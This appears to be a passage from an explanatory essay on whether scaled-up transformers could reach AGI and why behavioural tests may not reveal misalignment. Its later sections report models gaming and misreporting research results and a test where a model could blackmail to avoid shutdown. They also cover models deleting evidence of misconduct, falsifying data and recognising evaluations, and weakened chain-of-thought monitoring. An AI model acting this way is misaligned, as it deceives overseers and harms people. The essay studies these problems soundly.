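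Developers can also use more computation when the model runs, by letting it write a longer chain of thought or try a problem many times and keep the best result. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of being correct, 500 attempts will include a correct answer more than 99% of the time, but something has to identify it. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but no program can reliably pick the best of 500 business strategies. Reinforcement learning also depends on checking answers, so it and repeated attempts help most in mathematics and programming.

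*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training on 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. If a model is going to write very long answers for millions of people, making it smaller and training it for longer can be cheaper overall.

These methods still scale, but they require people to choose which problems to set and how to score them, so they depart somewhat from simply training larger networks. Branwen partly anticipated this in 2020, when he imagined a far larger transformer at the core of a reinforcement learning agent trained on thousands of tasks, such as coding. He asked whether people would soon be discussing such schemes casually, and in 2025 he added that the answer was "roughly, yes."

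### Results from 2026

AI has improved fastest at mathematics. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, contains very difficult problems with known answers. In 2025, the writer Benjamin Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of them by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

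AI soon began solving problems that no one had solved before. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI proof on one of the Millennium problems, showing that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard exercises and producing new insights.

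This is strong evidence against the prediction that larger models would only sound as if they were reasoning, since there was no existing proof for them to copy. It is less direct evidence for scale, because these systems also used reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and mathematics suits both unusually well. It also doesn't show much breadth, since a system could be better at mathematics than any living person and still be very bad at running a school.

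Software gives a somewhat broader test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of tasks and estimates the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. Outside METR's tests, Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI helped translate from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

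The time horizon trend is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. Horizon length can also be a misleading measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

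Completing week-long tasks on a benchmark also doesn't show that an AI can do a week of office work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the task lengths AI can handle with data that OpenAI and Google released on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. These estimates come partly from converting scores on other benchmarks into task lengths, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but only an enormous conversion error would close the gap.

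METR's own update supports the same conclusion. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A system that can do a week of well-specified programming meets a large part of most definitions of AGI, but nearly all intellectual work includes deciding what is worth doing.

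Forecasting world events is a useful comparison because it requires judgement and has little to do with proofs or code. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems in a summer 2026 tournament by 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. A year earlier, the gap was about 20 points. The sample can't show that the two sides are equal, and the four highest-ranked individuals were all human. Still, this result is better evidence of generality than a ten-point gain on FrontierMath would be.

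AI forecasting performance doesn't come from scale alone, though. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best forecasting systems usually have specialised software around the model. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind these systems, which suggests that the software provides a head start rather than an ability that general models can't acquire.

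Forecasts about AI have done worse. Todd compared 18 months of predictions with what happened and found that superforecasters, the people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were also too slow, and only the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to distrust confident claims that progress is about to stop, but it doesn't tell us when AGI will arrive, which depends heavily on how AGI is defined. In a survey cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), the median researcher expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but labour to be fully automated only in 2116.

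The newest evidence on the speed of progress comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is shaky. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

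METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of it. So most of the acceleration is an indirect effect of scale, which produced the models that are helping. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the effect compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Such compounding is far from certain, because the gains were measured on tasks with clear answers, which do not include choosing research directions. Faster research makes it more likely that people will reach AGI soon by extending existing methods, unless the AI systems helping them find a better architecture first.

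## Reasons to think something more is needed

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents might answer differently now, because the survey came before AI had solved famous open problems or finished week-long programming tasks, and expert forecasts from that time mostly underestimated the speed of progress.

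### Three claims about transformers

Someone could answer "unlikely" because they believe transformers can't become AGI at all, or because they believe transformers can do so only with additions such as a lasting memory. They could also have no view about the limits of transformers and expect a better design to overtake them. These beliefs have very different consequences for the first premise, that scaled-up transformers may become AGI.

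If transformers can't become AGI even with additions, the premise is false. To show this, a critic has to name an ability that AGI requires and that no system built around a transformer can have. This is hard because additions get around many of the network's own limits. For example, a transformer that is bad at multiplying ten-digit numbers can use a calculator.

If transformers need additions, the strong scaling hypothesis is false, but the premise still holds as long as the transformer provides most of the system's abilities. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, holds a view of this kind. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article from the AI news site Transformer, Cao compares a language model to a net that always has some small holes, however densely people weave it. He argues that a language model can't have truly new ideas on its own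 because its weights are fixed. That doesn't follow, since a calculator's circuits are fixed too, and it can multiply two numbers that nobody has ever multiplied. Even if he is right, his remedy keeps the language model and combines it with a program that manipulates explicit concepts.

If another design overtakes the transformer after transformers have reached AGI, the premise is still true. But if the other design reaches AGI first, the premise is useless for safety planning, even if transformers would have got there three years later. Since the premise is only that transformers may reach AGI, a critic would have to show that another design is very likely to get there first, and a one-in-three chance isn't enough.

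### LeCun: language models lack a model of the world

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, comes closest to saying that language models can't become general AI. In 2025, before he left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, he said that people would not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models), according to Transformer. He went further at Davos in January 2026, arguing that language models succeed because language is easy, and that nobody can buy a domestic robot or a car that drives itself everywhere because the physical world is hard (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

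LeCun thinks these systems lack a world model, a way to predict the results of their actions. A person carrying a full cup can imagine that tilting it would spill the drink, so they keep it level. LeCun said at Davos that he couldn't imagine agentic systems without this ability.

His alternative is called the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. Given a video of a glass falling off a table, a model trained to generate the next frame has to predict every pixel, including the pattern of the carpet. JEPA instead converts the current and next frames into more abstract representations and learns to predict the later representation from the earlier one, so it can leave out the carpet and keep the fact that the glass is falling. If the system also receives a possible action as input, it can compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. A robot using one version,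 Meta's V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

If LeCun is right, language models should do badly at long tasks that require foreseeing the results of their actions, even when scaled up. This prediction has done poorly in software, since an agent that works on a program for the equivalent of a week must somehow anticipate what its changes will break. LeCun could reply that code gives an error message within seconds, so the agent can try changes instead of predicting their effects. His view has held up better in the physical world. Transformer points out that language models have absorbed every book about driving and still can't drive a car.

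Researchers have also looked for world models inside transformers, with mixed results. In 2022, a team trained a small GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. The model's activations came to represent the board, and it used this representation to play. A later study trained transformers on driving directions in New York City until they predicted the next turn almost flawlessly. But the map implied by their internals was full of nonsensical routes, a flaw that may cause no errors until a road closes. So training on next-token prediction can produce a world model, but good predictions don't guarantee that it has.

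Purpose-built world models are still at an early stage. Google's Genie 3 generates realistic environments that an agent can walk around in, but only for a few minutes. The head of Odyssey, a world-model startup, told the publication Transformer in 2026 that current general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". They also need far more data, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is much scarcer than text, so companies are paying people to film themselves doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. Investors are willing to wait for returns, and LeCun's startup, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion without any plans to generate revenue.

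Much of LeCun's argument is about training on text rather than the transformer architecture. V-JEPA 2 is itself built from transformers, which process patches of video instead of words. Even if he is right that AGI needs a world model learned from video, the first AGI could still be a scaled-up transformer, though it wouldn't be a successor to ChatGPT.

### Sutton: language models do not learn from what they do

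Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is one of the main texts cited in favour of scaling, but Sutton doesn't think language models are a good example of it. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he argued that they learn to imitate what people say and never find out what happens when they act. Suppose a model in pretraining predicts "salt" where a cake recipe has "sugar". The training algorithm corrects the model because its prediction doesn't match the text, without anyone baking the cake. A system that learned the way Sutton has in mind would add the salt and learn from the result.

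He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake systems that depend on human text, just as general learning methods had overtaken chess programs built on human knowledge.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly answers Sutton's objection. For example, a model writes a program, other software runs it, and the result changes the model's weights, so the model learns from the consequences of its actions. Transformer credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use. The objection is therefore much stronger against GPT-3, from 2020, than against the models of 2026.

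The argument still has some force. Most of the knowledge in current models comes from text that people wrote, and reinforcement learning mainly improves how they reason with it. Reinforcement learning also works best when a program can check the answer. A hospital manager learns from decisions whose effects show up a year later, mixed with the effects of many other decisions, and nobody knows how to turn that into a reliable reward.

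David Silver, who studied under Sutton and led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research until 2026, is testing the strong version of the idea. His startup, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 to build systems that learn from experience without imitating human data at all. His best precedent is AlphaZero, which in 2017 beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, without training on any examples of chess games. But chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games. Silver's company has no product yet, so Sutton's prediction that such systems will win is still untested.

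### What a deployed model can learn

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a milder objection. At Davos in January 2026, he said that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". According to Kahn, the missing abilities Hassabis listed were learning from just a few examples, learning continuously, and better long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

Teaching a deployed model something in conversation doesn't change its weights. Suppose an accountant corrects a model on Monday by telling it that one supplier's prices already include tax. That one sentence is enough for the model to get the tax right when the accountant adds an invoice from the supplier, because attention can draw on the keys and values computed for the sentence. But those keys and values belong to that conversation, so in a new one on Tuesday, the model makes the original mistake again.

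The simplest repair is for software to save the sentence about the supplier in a file of notes and put it into the context on Tuesday. This works well for facts that fit into a sentence, but less well for skill. Someone who has processed 5,000 invoices may notice that one looks odd without being able to say why, so they couldn't write the reason down for a colleague. Keeping all 5,000 invoices in the context would preserve more, but contexts have a maximum length and long ones are expensive.

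The other repair is to change the weights. One small training step on the accountant's sentence would barely affect the model's behaviour. A large step, or many repetitions, would have more effect but could damage other abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The weights involved in invoices are also involved in French grammar and long division, and the loss on a sentence about invoices doesn't measure damage to those abilities. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old training data with the new. That is practical for a company that updates a model every few months, but much harder for an assistant that is supposed to learn something new every hour. The developer would also have to prevent users from teaching the model falsehoods.

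A separate problem is sample efficiency, or how many examples a system needs to learn something. Chinchilla's training text came to roughly a trillion words, which would take a person about 10,000 years to read at 300 words a minute for 16 hours a day. The publication Transformer compares its reporter, who learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's system has driven more than 130,000 times as far.

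That ratio exaggerates the difference. Waymo's cars keep driving because they carry passengers, so 200 million miles doesn't measure how much driving the system needed to learn. The reporter had also spent years seeing and moving before the first lesson, with a brain shaped by evolution. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning things relevant to the human world, rather than better learners in general. Still, a large gap probably remains after these corrections.

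A system could have continual learning without being able to learn from a few examples, or the reverse. If it updated its weights every night but needed 10,000 examples to learn each lesson, it would still learn too slowly to be trained on the job. Today's models have roughly the opposite problem, because they can learn from one example within a conversation but don't retain what they learned after it ends.

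### Tests of learning from experience

Hassabis's objection implies that models will fail to improve with practice, even at tasks where they start out fairly well. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (Epoch AI, July 2026) tested this with Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game that can take people dozens of games to master. Epoch AI gave leading models the rulebook and had them play up to 30 times. It encouraged them to take notes on the earlier games, and only the last fifth of the games counted towards the score.

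Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't improve from the first game to the last, and stayed far below the 20 of 21 objectives that an experienced human player reached. A player who tries different decks of cards should learn which are strong, but the models used a single type of deck for at least half of their practice games. When Epoch AI gave them a strategy guide by an experienced player, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a later guide with more specific instructions helped more. So part of the models' trouble was in using good notes, as well as in writing them.

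This result did not last long. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch AI then banned. Those scores are better evidence of the card's strength than of learning. Ou provides stronger evidence of learning in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do.

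The test allows learning only through repeated attempts and notes, so these models improved without any change to their weights. This is good evidence that transformers can get some lasting learning from additions such as notes. It's weaker evidence about jobs, because a card game has explicit rules and a score, and ten games provide much less experience than a job does.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test with six kinds of task, including database queries and forecasts of disease outbreaks. The tasks in a sequence share something a system can learn, such as how a codebase is organised or how an opponent plays. On the accompanying Snorkel AI leaderboard, also called *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with plain in-context learning. The same model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's software for coding agents, gained equally from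 experience but cost about a quarter more to run. These models date from before the improvement on the board game, so the ranking may already be out of date. Still, it suggests that more elaborate software around the model was not an easy fix for models of that generation.

Reasoning and planning, which were also on Hassabis's list, have improved a great deal since January 2026. But his definition of AGI is unusually demanding. It covers every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists, and he considers inventing an important conjecture much harder than proving one. The AI proofs of 2026 mostly settled questions that people had posed. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the Gemini programme, would probably have called today's models AGI seven years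 ago, but thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

Hassabis's views are still compatible with the first premise. In a 2026 podcast interview, he put the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. That leaves about an even chance that existing techniques will reach AGI with only smaller innovations, far more than the 10% that Christiano needed. And if a big idea is missing, it could be a better memory for a transformer.

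### Sutskever: back to research

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who did as much as anyone to show that scaling works, told Patel in November 2025 that 2020 to 2025 had been the age of scaling. He said it was now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He didn't expect another hundredfold increase in scale to transform what models can do.

Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique with one who practises for 100 hours and does almost as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thought that models resemble the first, because developers train them on huge numbers of problems similar to those in the tests. This would explain why models do better on tests than their usefulness at work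 would suggest.

On this view, models should keep excelling at tests while doing worse on real work that doesn't resemble their training. The large gap between benchmark results and companies' internal data on task length fits that prediction. Models' solutions to previously unsolved mathematical problems fit it less well, because nobody could have trained a model on the answers. Developers had certainly trained these systems on a lot of mathematics, though.

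Sutskever's claim about research is harder to test, because research never stopped. Better algorithms were already a large part of progress, mostly through small improvements to transformers and their training. If the age of research brings more improvements of this kind, it is compatible with prosaic AGI. It counts against the first premise only if the research leads away from transformers.

### Whether current models could find the missing ideas

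If AGI needs new ideas, AI might supply them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test in which Epoch AI examined whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper about it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access.

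Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, but its method made training much slower. Adjusting for that and counting only legitimate gains lowers the figure to 15%, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, while Sol left them out of its own. A company that used these models as researchers would have had to check everything they reported.

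Newer models had probably been trained on the paper, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye conclude that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

The test is limited because it compared the models with a human project that had succeeded, and most human projects don't. A good researcher with the same budget and no knowledge of the paper might also have failed. The test also covers only one method.

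Another study points in the same direction, though. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help. The original researchers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Among other failings, the agents were bad at abandoning approaches that weren't working and responded unimaginatively to flaws in the research design.

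Sherburn (2026) found a result much more favourable to AI in *TasteVal*, a benchmark in which a model receives a fixed research problem and designs a series of experiments for a separate coding agent to carry out. Sherburn measured how much computation the model needed to match the best of at least two human experts on each of eight tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used computation about 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts, at a thirtieth of the cost. The uncertainty is large (a range of 1.15 to 4.37), but even the low end favours the model.

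These findings are compatible. Sherburn's models were given a problem and a score to improve. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most tests of AI research do the same, and that success on them has led people to expect self-improving AI too soon. Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2026 when it said, according to The Decoder, that Claude could handle incremental work between major paradigm shifts. Current models can probably speed up the development of their successors considerably, but there is little evidence so far that they could invent a successor that works on a different principle.

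Poor performance at open-ended research is a reason to deny that today's transformers are AGI, but it also makes AI less likely to design a replacement for them soon. For now, people do most of that work, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to work on new architectures.

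## Why testing behaviour may not be enough

If scaled-up transformers become AGI, developers will need to find out whether a model is aligned before they rely on it. According to the third premise, giving the model tasks and watching what it does isn't enough to establish this.

### Same answers, different reasons

Imagine two models that pay a company's bills. In tests, both refuse to send money without a manager's approval. One has learned that payments need approval, while the other has learned that unapproved payments lead to low scores when the software keeps a log. Every test keeps a log, so the models give the same answers. When a customer installs the second model on a system without a log, it starts paying invoices that nobody approved.

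Any finite set of tests is compatible with many different procedures inside a model, a problem philosophers call underdetermination. Training has the same limitation, because it also adjusts the weights according to outputs. If two procedures earned the same scores during training, those scores did not favour either one.

The reasons for a model's behaviour don't always matter. If the second model only works on systems that keep a log, it is as safe as the first. Testing fails only where real use differs from the tests. Often the difference is an oversight, such as a type of invoice that nobody thought to include. The worst case is a model that can tell when it is being tested, because then every test differs from real use in a way that can affect its behaviour.

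### What a hundred clean tests are worth

Suppose a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in use. If it would, and it doesn't recognise tests, each test has a 5% chance of exposing it. A model that wouldn't misbehave passes everything. The developer runs 100 tests and the model passes them all. By Bayes' rule:

chance that it would misbehave = p·qⁿ / (p·qⁿ + 1 − p)

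Here p is the starting chance (0.1), n is the number of tests, and q is the chance that a misbehaving model passes a given test. If the model never recognises tests, q is 0.95. If it recognises 90% of them and behaves well in those, only one test in ten can expose it, so q rises to 0.995. If it recognises all of them, q is 1.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a misbehaving model passes all 100 | Chance that the model would misbehave, after 100 passes |
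|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 61% | 6% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

If a model recognises only some of its tests, a developer can compensate by running more. When it recognises 90% of them, it takes about 1,000 tests to get down to 0.07%. Running more tests doesn't help if the model recognises them all.

In practice, the developer doesn't know how many tests the model recognises. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a misbehaving model would recognise all of them, and otherwise it would recognise none. After the model passes 100 tests, the chance that it would misbehave is still 2.2%, more than thirty times the best case, and further tests barely reduce it. Finding out whether the model recognises tests would then be more useful than running another thousand tests.

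### The case of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced this problem in September 2025 with its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one of the company's tests, a model working as a business's assistant learns that it can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models and leading models from other companies were surprisingly likely to do it. An expanded set of such tests also included chances to sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for a crime. Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively twice in about 52,000 prompts from this set, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model.

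Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly remarked that someone was testing it. When a simulated user kept switching political opinions, it objected that people don't change their minds like that and that the user seemed to be testing it. Anthropic found remarks or refusals of this kind in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found unprompted remarks in 16.6% of its own runs, compared with 3.5% for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked outright whether a situation was a test, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models. So it had probably become more inclined to consider that it was being tested, rather than much better at detecting tests. Anthropic suspected that this was partly because it had added more training scenarios that resembled the tests.

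Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A developer could discard every transcript in which the model mentions a test and score the rest, but that works only if the model always says when it recognises one. To check, Anthropic compared features in earlier and final versions of Sonnet 4.5. Features are patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise. Those for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text were among the features whose activity had increased most on the test scenarios. For one set of scenarios, Anthropic measured activations only while the model processed the prompt, so the features there couldn't simply reflect suspicions the model had already written down.

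Anthropic then took 14 patterns that seemed related to evaluation awareness, weakened them one at a time while the model ran, and repeated some of the tests.

| Scenarios | Responses that mentioned a test | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour with a pattern weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the pattern |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent |
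| Chances to commit financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one of the 100 tempting situations, the model could delete files that proved its own misconduct. It normally refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic weakened a pattern that distinguishes tests from conversations, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that an unstated suspicion of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

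But interfering with a network's activations can also make it reason worse, and that could explain the misbehaviour. Weakening ten random features by the same amount produced no misbehaviour, which counts against this explanation. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Anthropic set the strength of the intervention by trial and error, and the model deleted the files without the written deliberation that usually comes before misbehaviour.

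The older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the tempting situations and over 40% of the research scenarios. Weakening the most effective pattern therefore undid most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement in the tempting situations, but no pattern undid more than a small part of it in the research scenarios. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explains some of the improvement but not all. That seems right, although the comparison is uneven, because Sonnet 4 ran without any pattern weakened, and weakening one might have made it misbehave more too.

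Anthropic found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool anyone. The interventions mostly made it more willing to go along with harmful instructions, which is still a serious problem for testers. In one audit scenario, the model ran a mine that was poisoning nearby villages' water. It recognised a test and refused to take part. When researchers weakened its feature for fake or suspicious content, it kept production going and described the effects on the villagers as a manageable trade-off. The refusal therefore doesn't show what the model would have done at a real mine.

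The first warning came from the model's own text, which anyone could read without looking inside the model. Examining its internals gave an estimate of how much the scores depended on the model's awareness that it was being evaluated, which no number of further transcripts would have provided.

### Evaluation awareness since then

According to a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic's next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, recognised the same scenarios so often that Anthropic withheld the full results. The tests were many variants of just three core scenarios, which is a weakness even if the model doesn't recognise them as tests. If a misbehaving model passes or fails all variants of a scenario together, 100 clean tests provide only as much evidence as three, and the 10% in the earlier calculation falls only to 8.7%.

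In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the internals of Claude Sonnet 5 seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. The latest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it. Recognition of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Anthropic models. cheema complains that Anthropic barely indicates how the choices changed. This matters because a model that double-checks its sums because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that decides not to steal for the same reason.

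OpenAI has run into the same problem. For OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the nonprofit Apollo Research tested whether Astra would falsify data in a simulated research task. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo also had only three days for testing. For both reasons, it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

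Evaluation awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it correctly believes are fake, these results are much weaker evidence of danger. However, the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their instructions.

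### Written reasoning reveals less

The chain of thought is the most useful evidence about a model's reasons that doesn't require reading its internals. For example, if the bill-paying model writes "no log here, so nobody will notice", a person or another model can catch it.

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra showed a substantial fall in what it calls monitorability, which is how well a second model, the monitor, can work out what the first one did. In one type of test, OpenAI adds a hint to the task, and the monitor must judge whether the hint changed the answer. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

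Most of the decline comes from shorter reasoning that leaves out or weakens the evidence the monitor needs. Sometimes Astra writes almost nothing. The difference mostly disappears when its reasoning is longer. An exception was some health questions that included a patient's opinion, where the opinion shifted Astra's answers but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent justification. Oddly, its final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

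Astra may write less reasoning simply because it needs less. It can do far more than earlier models without any written reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute's results suggest that the tasks it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold in length. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Astra sometimes escaped detection, but mostly when OpenAI told it to try.

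Reasons missing from Astra's chain of thought are hard to monitor whatever the cause, although the finding is not that Astra hides them from people. OpenAI still judged Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and it now monitors all of Astra's tool use. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that the results show it is important to have ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought. OpenAI is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

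### How opacity became a reason to study internals

People argued for looking inside models well before these results. In *Interpretability*, a 2021 call for research proposals written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Chris Olah divided safety problems into known and unknown ones. Known problems are those that developers can easily anticipate or see in a model's behaviour, so they can test for them and fix them with human feedback. Unknown problems are those that nobody thought to test for, the extreme example being a model that deliberately behaves well during training and pursues other goals afterwards.

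Olah compared this with ordinary software, where programmers run a program to see if it breaks but also read each other's code, which can reveal faults that no test was designed to find. If researchers could turn a network's weights into algorithms that people understand, they could review a model in the same way. As early evidence, Olah pointed to CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Researchers found neurons in it related to mental health, disability, pregnancy and other characteristics that studies of bias often overlook. One neuron for Asian culture made the phrase "I feel pressured" more probable.

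The CLIP example is good evidence that looking inside a model can suggest problems to test for. It's weaker evidence that tests would have missed those problems, because testing a model for bias about pregnancy is fairly easy once someone thinks to do it. A model that behaves well only while people are testing it would support Olah's argument much better.

*Transparency and AGI safety*, an essay from the same year, reached a similar conclusion by elimination. Its author knew of three ways to prevent misbehaviour in situations unlike those in training. The first, adversarial training, means searching for inputs that make a model fail and training it on them, but nobody can guarantee that the search finds every failure. The second, formal verification, requires describing every input a system might receive, which seems hopeless for a system that can read any text. That left the third, understanding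 the model's internals. The author admitted that the argument was not a proof and might reflect a lack of imagination.

The essay also gave reasons for understanding these models that don't depend on AI being dangerous. Its author thought AGI was fairly likely to go well by default, but expected that understanding models like GPT-3 would help people judge whether such methods could lead to AGI at all. If so, interpretability could also help test the first premise.

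Anthropic's 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* argued for investing in interpretability partly because good behaviour on tests can have more than one explanation. Anthropic expected that, if its other alignment research went well, its models would seem aligned even on very hard tests. That could mean that alignment was easy, or that the models were skilled at appearing aligned. Anthropic thought that telling these apart would be very difficult with interpretability and nearly impossible without it.

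In 2025, Amodei argued that many of the risks of generative AI ultimately come from its opacity. For instance, developers can't rule out deception by observing a model's behaviour, because deception makes that behaviour unreliable as evidence. He compared behavioural testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be somewhat informative, but nobody would rely on it.

The argument for understanding models' internals is strongest for hidden misalignment, which other methods have trouble detecting. Opacity explains less of the risk from misuse. Amodei hoped that people who could see inside a model might systematically block the tricks that get it to reveal dangerous knowledge. Perhaps they could, but people can still misuse technology they fully understand, such as guns.

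### What people would use it for

Supporters of interpretability have proposed at least five uses:

- Auditing a model before release. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5, and Amodei's long-term aim is a "brain scan" that would reveal a wide range of problems.
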